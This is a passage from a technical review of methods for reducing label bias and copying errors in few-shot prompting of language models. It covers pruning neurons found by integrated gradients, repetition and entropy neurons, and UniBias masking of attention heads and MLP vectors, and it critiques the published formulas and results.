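Copies also made up most of the errors when three small models had to form plurals or "-ing" forms. These tasks have so many possible answers that a wrong answer rarely matches an example's answer by chance. On a task that asks how many objects a sentence mentions, copies were only 10–24% of Llama-3-8B's errors, and pruning reduced that share to 4–15%.

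### Integrated gradients

Ali and colleagues found the neurons using integrated gradients, a method for dividing a network's output among its inputs that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) developed in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. The gradient alone, which measures how much the output changes when an input changes slightly, is simpler to use but misleading where the output has levelled off. For example, the function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$ rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ its gradient is zero, although the whole rise is due to $x$.

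Integrated gradients average the gradient along a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the actual input $x$, and multiply the average by the distance:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the full rise of 1. In general, the contributions of all inputs add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness.

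*Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021) applied the method to single MLP neurons by scaling a neuron's activation from zero up to its normal value. Ali and colleagues do the same, but they measure the effect on the gap between a label in the prompt and the correct answer. Let $P_\alpha$ be the model's probabilities when neuron $j$ has $\alpha$ times its normal activation, $y_i$ the label of demonstration $i$, and $c$ the correct answer. The neuron's score on one prompt is

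$$s_j = \sum_i \int_0^1 \frac{d\,|\Delta_i(\alpha)|}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha, \qquad \Delta_i(\alpha) = P_\alpha(y_i) - P_\alpha(c).$$

They approximate the integral with 20 steps. Because only one neuron changes, completeness reduces the score to a simple difference:

$$s_j = \sum_i \big(|\Delta_i(1)| - |\Delta_i(0)|\big).$$

The score therefore approximates the effect of setting that one neuron to zero. It may not predict the effect of pruning hundreds of neurons together, just as the effect of ablating one head in Qwen3-4B did not predict the effect of ablating 24.

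Another problem with the absolute value is that it can raise a neuron's copying score when the neuron suppresses a label from the prompt. Suppose that on the "Octopus" prompt the model wrongly answers 2, and gives the right answer, 3, a probability of 30% and the other label, 5, a probability of 10%. If a neuron has lowered the probability of 5 from 15% to 10%, it has widened the gap between 3 and 5 from 15 to 20 points, which adds 0.05 to its copying score.

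### Choosing which neurons to prune

Ali and colleagues generated 400 vowel-counting prompts, each with two demonstrations whose labels differed from each other and from the correct answer to the query. They reserved 100 prompts for validation. Of the other 300, they scored the neurons using only the prompts on which the model answered with one of the two labels.

They then pruned the highest-scoring neurons of one layer at a time, from 1% to 10% of the layer in steps of one percentage point. They kept the layer and percentage that gave the highest accuracy on the validation prompts and used that pruned model for every other task, so the method needs no data from the task it is meant to improve.

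Before averaging a neuron's scores, they rescaled them to lie between 0 and 1. With $D$ for the set of prompts,

$$R_j = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{p \in D}\frac{s_j(p) - \min_{p'} s_j(p')}{\max_{p'} s_j(p') - \min_{p'} s_j(p')}.$$

The published formula takes the minimum and maximum from the neuron's own scores, so the ranking ignores the size of the neuron's effect. Three invented neurons, each scored on three prompts, illustrate this.

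| Effect of the neuron on copying | Scores | Average score | $R_j$ |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Strong increase on one prompt | 0.30, 0, 0 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| Tiny increase on two prompts | 0.003, 0.003, 0 | 0.002 | 0.67 |
| Strong decrease on one prompt | −0.30, 0, 0 | −0.10 | 0.67 |

The neuron that most promotes copying ranks last, and one that reduces copying ties for first. The validation step can still select a set of neurons whose removal helps, whatever the ranking measures. But if the ranking follows this formula, being in the pruned set is weak evidence that a neuron promotes copying.

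### Where the pruned neurons are

Ali and colleagues list the pruning settings for ten models. The layer selected in validation was the first in five of them, including GPT-2 Small and Bloom-1.1B, and between a quarter and three fifths of the way up in the other five. In GPT-2 Small, pruning 5% of the first layer removes about 154 of that layer's 3,072 neurons.

Neurons in the first MLP cannot be responding to a label that an induction head has already copied, because only one layer of attention heads comes before them, which is too few for an induction head. They must influence copying indirectly. Pruning affects every position, not just the last, so they may do this by changing how the model represents the words and labels in the prompt. In Qwen3-4B, by contrast, the neurons that directly favoured a wrong answer from the demonstrations were mostly in the last three layers.

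Two of the ten models were versions of Mamba, which has no attention heads and instead carries information along the text in a running state. In both, Ali and colleagues pruned weights at the input of a layer, and they selected the first layer through validation. The similarity to the transformers suggests that, at least in these models, the method finds something other than a component that works with induction heads.

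### Results on 18 tasks

Ali and colleagues tested the pruned models on seven tasks with letters, numbers and lists, five with word forms and antonyms, and six with facts, such as naming a country's capital. The table shows accuracy before and after pruning for GPT-2 Small, averaged over five runs.

| Task | One demonstration | Four demonstrations |
|---|---:|---:|
| Next letter | 2% → 15% | 46% → 68% |
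| Lowercase to uppercase | 24% → 53% | 100% → 100% |
| Verb to "-ing" form | 10% → 30% | 43% → 57% |
| Antonym | 6% → 19% | 11% → 25% |
| Country to capital | 11% → 11% | 25% → 25% |
| Landmark to country | 18% → 18% | 20% → 20% |
| Average of all 18 tasks | 27% → 35% | 49% → 55% |

The gains were smaller in OPT-2.7B, the largest model tested on all 18 tasks. Its average accuracy rose from 39% to 44% with one demonstration and from 69% to 71% with four. The largest gain across the eight transformers was in OPT-1.3B, where accuracy at converting letters to lowercase with two demonstrations rose from 24% to 83%. No result fell by more than 4 percentage points.

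Factual tasks generally improved least. This makes sense if pruning only removes a wrong answer that was blocking the right one, because a model that has not learned a capital will still get it wrong. Even so, with four demonstrations, Bloom-560M improved from 7% to 20% at naming the US state of a national park, a task whose answers can be several tokens long.

The benefit also shrinks as models become more accurate. On four word-form tasks, pruning raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 68% to 73% with one demonstration, but only from 89% to 90% with four. With four demonstrations, adding a task description to the prompt raised GPT-2 Small's accuracy from 37% to 41%, pruning alone raised it to 47%, and the two together to 50%.

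Ali and colleagues increased the number of demonstrations to 64 for Bloom-560M and OPT-350M. The pruned models still outperformed the unpruned ones, but the gap narrowed. For Bloom-560M, the gap was largest with up to about 20 demonstrations.

They also tested larger models on real text. Pruning improved Llama-2 on SST-2 and SST-5, which has five sentiment ratings instead of two, and Llama-3-8B on counting objects. In these tests, pruning also did better than two methods that leave the model unchanged, one that weights the demonstrations and one that searches for a better instruction.

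ICLEval, a benchmark of few-shot abilities, tests exact copying from the prompt in two of its six categories, and pruning the "copying neurons" improved scores on both. Llama-7B rose from 0.87 to 0.91 on unstructured text and from 0.33 to 0.38 on structured text, while Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B gained one or two points on each. The name "copying neurons" does not fit these results well, because pruning neurons that promote copying in general should lower the scores. Either the neurons promote only the wrong kind of copying, or pruning helps for some other reason.

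### Do the gains depend on which neurons are pruned?

Ali and colleagues compared their method with three variants on two tasks in three small models. One variant attributed the model's highest probability instead of the gap between labels and correct answer, another skipped the rescaling, and the third pruned random neurons. The table shows four of the 24 comparisons.

| Accuracy | OPT-350M, uppercase, one demonstration | GPT-2 Small, uppercase, one demonstration | GPT-2 Small, antonyms, four demonstrations | Bloom-560M, antonyms, four demonstrations |
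|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No pruning | 24% | 24% | 11% | 73% |
| Full method | 51% | 53% | 25% | 77% |
| Highest probability | 30% | 37% | 25% | 73% |
| No rescaling | 37% | 45% | 22% | 77% |
| Random neurons | 23% | 34% | 13% | 75% |

The full method always did at least as well as the variants, so the choice of neurons matters. But the gap between the labels and the correct answer is not always essential, since attributing the highest probability worked equally well for antonyms in GPT-2 Small. In the same model, pruning random neurons achieved about a third of the gain on uppercase letters.

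The random control is also at a disadvantage. For GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers, the full method selects the best of 120 combinations of layer and percentage, while the random control uses only the final percentage. Some of the full method's advantage may come from this search. A fairer control would choose the best of 120 random sets on the same validation prompts.

Fine-tuning on the vowel-counting task did not reproduce the gains from pruning. Ali and colleagues tried several learning rates, batch sizes and training lengths, and tested the best version on the word-form and antonym tasks. With four demonstrations, Bloom-560M scored 50% both before and after fine-tuning, compared with 59% after pruning. GPT-2 Small scored 37% before fine-tuning, 35% after fine-tuning and 47% after pruning. They also report that pruning gave similar gains when they used other tasks to find the neurons,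 and that its side effects on other abilities were mostly small.

### Task vectors and induction heads after pruning

Ali and colleagues extracted task vectors to test whether pruning helps a model recognise the task. A task vector is the residual stream at one layer, at the last position of a few-shot prompt. Inserting it into a prompt without demonstrations can make the model perform the task, as a function vector can. They tested pairs of tasks in four models, including plurals and capitals in OPT-2.7B, and found that vectors from the pruned model gave higher accuracy than vectors from the original.

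The prompt that receives the vector has no labels to copy, so better accuracy there suggests that the vector represents the task more clearly. This supports their view that the pruned neurons had interfered with recognising the task. However, they do not specify which model received the improved vector. If it was the pruned model, part of the gain could come from how its later layers use the vector.

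They also measured how much induction heads contribute to the model's predictions before and after pruning. They used 100 prompts and applied integrated gradients to the 2% of heads with the highest induction scores and, for comparison, the 2% with the lowest.

| Average attribution | Before pruning | After pruning |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama-2, highest 2% | 0.121 | 0.129 |
| Llama-2, lowest 2% | 0.110 | 0.113 |
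| Llama-3, highest 2% | 0.162 | 0.171 |
| Llama-3, lowest 2% | 0.145 | 0.145 |

The strongest induction heads gained 6–7%, so pruning does not work by disabling them. Ali and colleagues conclude that it instead removes a tendency to copy unconditionally. The gain is weak evidence for this, because heads with almost no induction behaviour score nearly as high on the same measure. If pruning makes the model more confident in its answers, the attributions could also rise because there is more probability to divide among the components.

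### When the right answer is already in the prompt

Ali and colleagues' definition cannot distinguish copying errors from other errors in the setting where researchers usually measure label bias, a two-label task whose demonstrations include both labels. The only possible wrong label is always in the prompt, so every error counts as a copying error, even if the model ignores the demonstrations and misreads every review. In the formula for the chance level, $d = 1$ and $K = 2$, which gives 100%. A fall in copying errors therefore means only that accuracy has risen.

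The vowel-counting prompts have the opposite problem, because the right answer is never among the labels and a model can score higher simply by avoiding every label it has seen. The same is true of the validation prompts, so the search for the best layer and percentage could favour changes that discourage repetition in general. Such changes would harm ordinary few-shot classification, as copy suppression can when the model has copied the right label.

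Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, showed how much this difference matters by training two models with a billion parameters each. They trained one normally. For the other, they left out of the training loss every token that completed a two-token sequence seen earlier in the text, about 32% of all tokens. This greatly weakened the model's ability to copy. They then tested both models with five demonstrations.

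| Accuracy | Normal training | Training that discourages copying |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sentiment, right label allowed in the prompt | 64.6% | 17.4% |
| Sentiment, right label excluded | 2.7% | 36.8% |
| Average of 34 tasks, right answer allowed | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| Average of 34 tasks, right answer excluded | 15.1% | 22.1% |

Weakening copying in the same way lowered sentiment accuracy by 47 points in one test and raised it by 34 in the other. A method tuned only on prompts that exclude the right answer could therefore score well on those prompts and still make a classifier much less accurate.

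Pruning did not have this effect in Ali and colleagues' experiments. They tested Llama-2-7B on SST-2 with equal numbers of positive and negative demonstrations, so that the right label was always in the prompt.

| Accuracy on SST-2 | Two demonstrations | Four | Six |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original model | 87.3% | 92.0% | 92.3% |
| Original model, balanced demonstrations | 88.1% | 92.0% | 92.4% |
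| Pruned model | 89.8% | 92.2% | 92.6% |

They argue from this that pruning addresses copying itself rather than an imbalance in the data. The result counts against the idea that pruning merely discourages repeating labels, since a model that avoided both labels would fail on every review. But with four or six demonstrations, the gain is only two reviews in a thousand. The test also doesn't show which mistakes pruning corrected. The pruned model might lean less towards one label, follow the last demonstration less, or read the reviews better.

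Counting how often the model predicts each label before and after pruning, especially while varying the order of the demonstrations, would distinguish the first two possibilities from the third. Ali and colleagues did not report such counts. Their results are good evidence that pruning a few neurons can improve few-shot accuracy in small models, but not that it reduces majority label bias or recency bias.

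### Repetition neurons

Other researchers have found that removing some neurons linked to copying makes few-shot prediction worse. *Repetition Neurons* (2024) identified MLP neurons that become more active when a model starts repeating itself. Switching them on during generation caused more repetition than switching on random neurons, although random neurons also caused a lot.

In *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) tested how such neurons affect few-shot prediction in Llama-3.1-8B. They ranked neurons by how much their average activation increased from the 30 tokens before a repetition started to the next 30. Unlike Ali and colleagues' scores, this ranking does not use the model's errors.

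Their main tasks were to distinguish sequences with a pattern, such as "XHXH", from sequences without one, using "Foo" and "Bar" as labels. With ten demonstrations, setting 250 repetition neurons in the last fifth of the layers to zero reduced recall on the patterned sequences (the share the model labelled correctly) by 38 to 68 percentage points. Zeroing 250 in the middle fifth reduced it by only 2 to 7 points. Ablating the top 3% of induction heads reduced recall by 53 to 77 points, and ablating these heads together with the late neurons reduced it by more than 90 points on three of the five tasks.

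Recall on the sequences without a pattern often rose after the same ablations, which Doan and colleagues interpret as a weaker bias towards detecting patterns. The rise also means that, as with Yu and Ananiadou's "foo" and "bar" heads, the fall on one class overstates the loss of ability.

The late repetition neurons matter for ordinary labels too, though much less. On SST-2 with five demonstrations, ablating them lowered the F1 score from 0.889 to 0.857. Ablating random neurons in the same layers gave 0.901, and ablating the middle repetition neurons gave 0.896. Without demonstrations, ablating the late neurons changed almost nothing, which suggests that they help the model use the demonstrations.

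These results may be compatible with those of Ali and colleagues. Doan and colleagues' main tasks require the model to repeat a label from the prompt, whereas many of Ali and colleagues' tasks require an answer that isn't in the prompt. The two methods may also select different neurons. Doan and colleagues found that the harmful ablations were in the last layers, while Ali and colleagues' search never selected a layer in the last third of a transformer.

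### Entropy neurons

A few neurons in the final layer, called entropy neurons, seem to reduce copying. They change how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, but have little effect on how it ranks them. The value vector $v$ of such a neuron is nearly perpendicular to the rows of the output embedding, so $u_y \cdot v$ is close to zero for every token $y$. The vector still makes the residual stream longer, so the final normalisation divides all the other contributions by a larger number. This shrinks all the scores together and makes the model less certain.

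In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) tested whether these neurons restrain copying in five models with up to 8 billion parameters. Each prompt stated a falsehood and then repeated it without the last word, as in "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". The model could copy "Italy", recall "France" or give some other answer. They replaced each entropy neuron's activation with its average and compared the effect with that of doing the same to 100 random sets of neurons.

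Ablating entropy neurons had the clearest effect on prompts where the model had originally given neither the true answer nor the copied one. In Llama-3-8B, 6.2% of these answers changed to the copied one, compared with 0.2% when random neurons were ablated. The share was between 2.0% and 3.3% in GPT-2, Phi-1.5 and Pythia-1.4B, but zero in Mistral-7B. The evidence that ablation increases copying is much weaker for prompts where the model had originally recalled the true answer. On those prompts, ablating entropy neurons led to more copying than ablating random neurons in Phi-1.5 and Mistral-7B, but less in the other three models.

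The ablation changed the source of only 0.1% to 1.0% of answers overall, but the effect depends heavily on the replacement value. In GPT-2, setting the activations to their average changed the source of 0.3% of answers, while setting them to their most common value changed it for 93.8%. Tighidet and colleagues' results therefore do not give a stable estimate of how strongly these neurons restrain copying.

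The effect should be small, because dividing all scores by the same number brings the probabilities closer together but does not change which answer is most probable. Entropy neurons can therefore change an answer only to the extent that their vectors also favour some tokens over others. In few-shot classification, they could make a biased model more or less confident, but they are unlikely to be the reason it prefers one label.

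## Finding and masking biased heads and vectors with UniBias

UniBias targets label bias directly, unlike Ali and colleagues' pruning method. Zhou and colleagues designed it to find attention heads and MLP value vectors that favour the same label on every query, and to mask them while the model runs. It requires access to the model's internals and a few dozen examples from the task, but no training.

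1. Run the model on a set of queries from the task. At the last position, record the output of every attention head and the activation of every MLP neuron.
2. Multiply each head's output and each MLP value vector by the output embedding to get its label logits. If a label has several tokens, use the first.
3. Flag every component that passes three tests: its output relates to the labels, favours some of them over others, and hardly changes from query to query.
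4. Mask the flagged components and measure the model's average score for each label on 20 examples per class.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with other thresholds, and keep the set of components whose removal leaves the average scores most even.

### The three tests

Let $a_y^{(k)}$ be a head's label logit for label $y$ on query $k$. Write $\bar a_y$ for the average of $a_y^{(k)}$ over the queries and $\sigma_y$ for its standard deviation. The test for relatedness requires a large sum of average label logits, $\sum_y \bar a_y > \theta_1$. The test for steadiness requires little variation relative to the averages:

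$$\sum_y w_y\,\frac{\sigma_y}{\bar a_y} < \theta_3, \qquad w_y = \frac{\bar a_y}{\sum_z \bar a_z}.$$

The printed definition of $w_y$ has an extra summation sign, which is presumably a misprint because it would make every weight 1. With the weights as written here, the averages cancel and the left side is $\sum_y \sigma_y / \sum_y \bar a_y$.

The test for unevenness compares each label logit with $\mu^{(k)}$, the mean of all the label logits on the same query. With $p$ queries and $c$ labels, the paper prints it as

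$$\frac{1}{p}\sum_{k=1}^{p}\frac{1}{c}\sum_{y}\left(a_y^{(k)} - \mu^{(k)}\right) > \theta_2.$$

Zhou and colleagues cannot have used this formula as written, because deviations from a mean always add up to zero. For example, label logits of 1.0 and 0.4 have a mean of 0.7 and deviations of +0.3 and −0.3. No component could therefore pass the test with a positive threshold. The formula must be missing an absolute value or a square around each deviation.

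The result also depends on whether the averaging over queries comes before or after the absolute value. A head that favours the right label on every query has large deviations on each one, but they cancel if the logits are averaged first. The printed formula takes the deviations query by query, while the paper's text describes comparing each label's average logit with the overall average. If the printed order is right, useful heads also score as uneven, and only the steadiness test keeps them from being masked.

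An MLP value vector has the same label logits on every query, so the tests for relatedness and unevenness depend only on the weights. The steadiness test requires the standard deviation of the neuron's activation $m$, divided by its average, to be below a threshold. This ratio doesn't depend on scale, so a neuron that is almost inactive on every query can pass as easily as one that is strongly active. In Llama models, a neuron's average activation can be negative, which makes the ratio as printed negative too, so the neuron passes however much its activation varies.

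### An example with two heads

Suppose that two heads have the following label logits on four film reviews. The numbers are invented.

| Label logits | Head A, "positive" | Head A, "negative" | Head B, "positive" | Head B, "negative" |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Good review 1 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Good review 2 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Bad review 1 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Bad review 2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
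| Average | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Standard deviation | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Head A favours "positive" on every review, while head B always favours the correct label. The next table shows the results of the tests with invented thresholds. The unevenness test uses the absolute value of each deviation.

| Test | Required | Head A | Head B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Relatedness | above 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
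| Unevenness | above 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Steadiness | below 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.71 |

UniBias flags head A because it passes all three tests, but does not flag head B because its output varies too much. Masking head A lowers "positive" relative to "negative" by 0.6 on all four reviews.

The tests can also give wrong results because they do not measure the difference between the label logits, which alone determines the model's answer. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to "positive" and subtracts 1.0 from "negative" on every query. It is more biased than head A, but its label logits sum to zero, so it fails the relatedness test. The same test probably excludes most heads that write against the last label, since they lower label scores. This helps because masking those heads can increase recency bias.

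A head that adds a lot to both labels has the opposite problem. Suppose it adds 6.0 to "positive" and 5.0 to "negative" on good reviews, and 5.0 and 5.1 on bad ones. Its outputs separate the good reviews from the bad ones perfectly, but its steadiness score is 0.05 because the differences are small compared with the totals. UniBias would flag it under the thresholds above.

### How the search sets the thresholds

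The thresholds come from a grid search on a support set, which contains 20 training examples for each class. For each combination of thresholds $t$, UniBias masks the components that pass and averages the model's label logits over the support set. It keeps the combination with the most even averages:

$$t^{*} = \arg\min_t \operatorname{Bias}\big(P(t)\big).$$

$P(t)$ is the average label logits, and "Bias" is the measure of unevenness from the second test. The missing absolute value or square is a problem here too, because the printed formula would give every combination a score of zero, leaving no basis for selecting one over another.

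Many threshold combinations flag the same components, so the search compares fewer distinct sets than combinations. On SST-2, 80 combinations of thresholds for MLP vectors produced only four different sets. This limits how closely the search can fit the support set by chance. The search also doesn't use accuracy, and it needs labels only to draw the same number of examples from each class.

Masking sets the activations of the flagged MLP neurons to zero and switches off the flagged heads, so neither adds anything to the residual stream. Once the search is done, the masked model answers queries as quickly as the original.

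### Results on twelve datasets

Zhou and colleagues tested UniBias on Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B with one demonstration per label and five draws of demonstrations. They compared it with contextual calibration, domain-context calibration and prototypical calibration. On the 7B model, UniBias raised average accuracy over 12 datasets from 67.07% to 70.46%, while domain-context calibration, the best of the calibration methods, reached 68.70%. On the 13B model, UniBias raised the average from 72.54% to 75.51%, compared with 73.06% for contextual calibration.

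The table compares UniBias with the best calibration method for each dataset. CR contains customer reviews, MR contains film reviews, and TREC contains questions to classify by answer type. In MNLI and RTE, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In COPA, it is to choose the more plausible cause or effect of an event. MMLU contains exam questions.

| Accuracy (%) | 7B, uncorrected | 7B, best calibration | 7B, UniBias | 13B, uncorrected | 13B, best calibration | 13B, UniBias |
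|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SST-2 | 87.2 | 94.2 | 94.5 | 93.9 | 95.4 | 95.5 |
| CR | 91.5 | 92.6 | 92.6 | 91.0 | 92.2 | 92.3 |
| MR | 89.4 | 92.4 | 92.2 | 90.1 | 93.2 | 92.2 |
| SST-5 | 47.0 | 55.4 | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.6 | 51.8 |
| AGNews | 85.6 | 89.1 | 88.3 | 89.1 | 89.3 | 88.7 |
| TREC | 72.9 | 77.2 | 80.8 | 74.7 | 83.8 | 81.3 |
| MNLI | 53.8 | 53.4 | 55.0 | 62.4 | 63.9 | 64.7 |
| RTE | 66.2 | 65.5 | 67.7 | 76.1 | 75.3 | 78.2 |
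| WiC | 50.0 | 57.1 | 53.7 | 54.5 | 55.7 | 57.9 |
| COPA | 67.6 | 67.8 | 69.0 | 67.5 | 76.8 | 83.2 |
| ARC | 51.9 | 53.1 | 53.1 | 66.5 | 64.9 | 66.8 |
| MMLU | 41.7 | 43.7 | 44.8 | 53.5 | 51.8 | 53.6 |

At least one calibration method did better than UniBias on MR, SST-5 and AGNews in both models, on WiC in the 7B model and on TREC in the 13B model. On CR and ARC in the 7B model, the best calibration method tied with UniBias. Choosing the best calibration method for each dataset after seeing the results would give the 7B model an average of 70.1%, nearly the same as with UniBias.

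UniBias's clearest advantage is that it rarely lowers accuracy, which matters because nobody knows in advance which calibration method will work on a new dataset. Each of the three calibration methods lowered accuracy in nine of the 24 combinations of model and dataset, sometimes severely. For example, prototypical calibration reduced the 7B model's accuracy on ARC from 51.9% to 40.4%. UniBias lowered accuracy only once, by half a percentage point on AGNews in the 13B model.

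The gains are also uneven across datasets. SST-2, TREC and SST-5 account for more than half of the total gain in the 7B model. The 13B model gains 15.7 points on COPA, but that test set has only 100 questions. Without COPA, the 13B model's average gain falls from 3.0 to 1.8 points.

The methods used different data. UniBias used real queries balanced across the classes, which should give a better estimate of the bias than the artificial inputs used by contextual and domain-context calibration. Prototypical calibration had weaker results than UniBias even though it used more examples (200 per class), so the amount of data alone does not explain the difference.

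UniBias also had the highest accuracy on SST-2, COPA and MMLU when Zhou and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations given to the 7B model from zero to four per label. They report that it beat all three calibration methods in GPT-J and GPT2-XL too, and that it raised GPT2-XL's accuracy on SST-2 by more than 20 points.

### Masking only heads or only MLP vectors

Zhou and colleagues masked the selected heads and the selected MLP vectors separately in Llama-2-7B. Masking the heads helped more on average, though not on every dataset.

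| Accuracy (%) | Nothing masked | MLP vectors only | Heads only | Both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SST-2 | 87.2 | 94.2 | 94.2 | 94.5 |
| TREC | 72.9 | 73.0 | 80.7 | 80.8 |
| SST-5 | 47.0 | 47.1 | 52.7 | 53.8 |
| AGNews | 85.6 | 85.5 | 86.3 | 88.3 |
| MNLI | 53.8 | 54.6 | 52.8 | 55.0 |
| Average of 12 datasets | 67.1 | 68.4 | 69.7 | 70.5 |

On TREC and SST-5, nearly all of the gain came from masking heads. On MNLI, masking only heads lowered accuracy, while masking both heads and vectors raised it. Masking both raised AGNews by 2.7 points, much more than the combined effects of masking each alone.

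On SST-2, masking only heads or only MLP vectors produced a gain of about 7 points, and masking both added only another 0.3. If each caused a separate part of the bias, masking one should leave the other part in place. Removing part of the bias may be enough to correct most answers on this dataset. But the search selects for balanced output, so it could also mask enough heads to compensate for bias that comes from MLPs, or enough MLP vectors to compensate for bias that comes from heads.

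### Sensitivity to the prompt

Zhou and colleagues also compared Llama-2-7B's accuracy with and without UniBias as they changed the demonstrations, their order and the prompt template. They varied the order on AGNews, which has four labels and therefore more possible orders, and varied the demonstrations and template on SST-2. The eight templates differed in wording and label words. One ended in "It was" and used the labels "good" and "bad", while another asked whether a review was positive and used "Yes" and "No".

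Changing the prompt made accuracy vary by 8 to 26 percentage points without UniBias, depending on what was changed, and always by less than 4 points with it. However, UniBias chooses which components to mask separately for each prompt. The experiment shows that choosing them this way can correct each prompt's bias, but not whether masking one fixed set of components would make a model less sensitive to its prompt.

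Calibration also makes accuracy more stable. On SST-2, the standard deviation over the five draws of demonstrations fell from 6.0 points to 0.6 with UniBias and to 1.2 with domain-context calibration. Averaged over all 12 datasets, it fell from 3.2 points to 1.6 with either method. Masking internal components therefore seems to stabilize accuracy no better in general than correcting the output, although it raises average accuracy more.

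### How much data the search needs

Results levelled off at about 20 examples per class in tests with support sets of 5 to 50 per class, though SST-2 needed fewer. Unlabelled examples worked about as well, provided there were about 40 per class, or 80 for a two-label task.

UniBias needs extra data, which limits its use. *Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning* (2025) raises this objection to some calibration methods, since examples beyond the demonstrations may not be available in a few-shot setting. On TREC, which has six classes, UniBias uses 120 labelled examples to correct a prompt that contains six. A user with that many labelled examples could put more of them in the prompt, but Zhou and colleagues tested no more than four demonstrations per label.

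Unlabelled examples are a safe substitute only if the classes are about equally common. Suppose an unbiased model gives "positive" a 1-nat advantage on good reviews and "negative" a 1-nat advantage on bad ones, on average. If 80% of the support set is good reviews, the average advantage for "positive" is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 nats. The search would treat this as bias and look for components whose removal shifts the scores by 0.6 nats towards "negative". Good reviews on which "positive" had led by less than 0.6 nats would then be misclassified.

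Even with balanced classes, equal average scores do not guarantee accurate predictions. Suppose the advantage for "positive" is −1 nat on every bad review, +5 on half of the good reviews and +0.5 on the other half. Every prediction is correct, but the average advantage is +0.875. Subtracting that amount to balance the scores would change the predictions for the second half of the good reviews to "negative" and reduce accuracy from 100% to 75%.

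### Does UniBias remove the root causes?

Zhou and colleagues argue that UniBias makes a model less sensitive to its prompt because it removes the root causes of bias. They reason that biased behaviour originates in the attention heads and MLPs, which contain nearly all of the model's parameters. Almost any behaviour of a language model originates there, so this reasoning does not show that the components UniBias masks caused the bias.

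The selection rules suggest that UniBias works partly as calibration. Guo and Yuan point out that, for two labels, standard calibration methods differ only in where they place the cutoff for answering "positive". A component that UniBias masks adds nearly the same amount to the label scores on every query, so removing its direct contribution also just shifts the cutoff. The search selects the shift that makes the average scores most even on the support set. The direct effect of UniBias is therefore close to that of batch calibration on a balanced sample, except that UniBias is limited to the few shifts that the flagged sets provide.

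Balanced output after masking is weak evidence that the masked component caused the bias. Suppose that a head copies the last label and adds 0.5 nats for "positive" on average, but varies too much between queries to pass the steadiness test. Suppose also that two MLP vectors cancel each other, one adding 0.5 nats for "positive" and the other 0.5 for "negative". The bias comes from the head, but masking the first vector balances the output. If the user then reversed the demonstrations, the head would add to "negative" instead, and the masked model would be more biased than the original.

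Masking can still do more than move a cutoff, because it changes what the later layers receive. Measuring how well the model ranks the queries would be a good check, since calibration with two labels only moves the cutoff and cannot change the ranking. If masking made good reviews outscore bad ones more often, it would have improved the model's ability to distinguish them as well as its balance between the labels. Zhou and colleagues report accuracy, which combines the two effects, so the 13B model's result on COPA (83.2%, against 76.8% for the best calibration method) could come from a better ranking or only from a better cutoff.

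A comparison with batch calibration, which Zhou and colleagues did not test, would also help. *RBCorr* (2026), which proposes another correction for biased answers, left domain-context and prototypical calibration out of its experiments because batch calibration had generally outperformed both in earlier work. Another useful comparison would be a control that applies the same search to random sets of components and keeps the set that best balances the output. If the random sets worked nearly as well, the three tests would add little.

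The choice of heads may also depend on how researchers read their outputs. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026) studied social bias in Qwen and Llama models and selected ten heads under each of two readings, but the two selections shared only two or three heads. In one test, changing the prompt changed the measure of bias by 0.787, while masking the selected heads did not change it. Social bias is a different problem from label bias, but UniBias uses a similar step when it converts the outputs of heads in all layers into label logits with the final output embedding.

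### A test on reordered options

If UniBias removed the causes of bias, a model's answers should depend less on irrelevant details of the prompt. In *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested this by presenting the answer options in every possible order. They used UniBias as a baseline for their own training method on four benchmarks where the model judges which of two responses is better, and on three sets of multiple-choice questions.

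UniBias raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy on all seven benchmarks, including from 60.8% to 79.7% on PreferenceBench. It lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on four of them, including from 79.3% to 66.6% on RewardBench. The share of RewardBench pairs on which Qwen3-8B chose the same response in both orders fell from 73.8% to 45.9%, and its answers became more dependent on the order of the options on five of the seven benchmarks. PriDe, a method that corrects the output for a preference between option letters, lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on only one benchmark.

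Accuracy can also rise while order bias gets worse. On JudgeBench, UniBias raised the Llama model's accuracy from 35.0% to 50.2%, but the share of pairs on which the model chose the same response in both orders fell from 34.8% to 23.0%. Zheng and colleagues may have tuned UniBias less carefully than their own method, and these tasks differ from few-shot classification. Still, the results for Qwen3-8B are hard to reconcile with the claim that masking removes the causes of bias in general.

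## Rescaling components, compared with correcting the output

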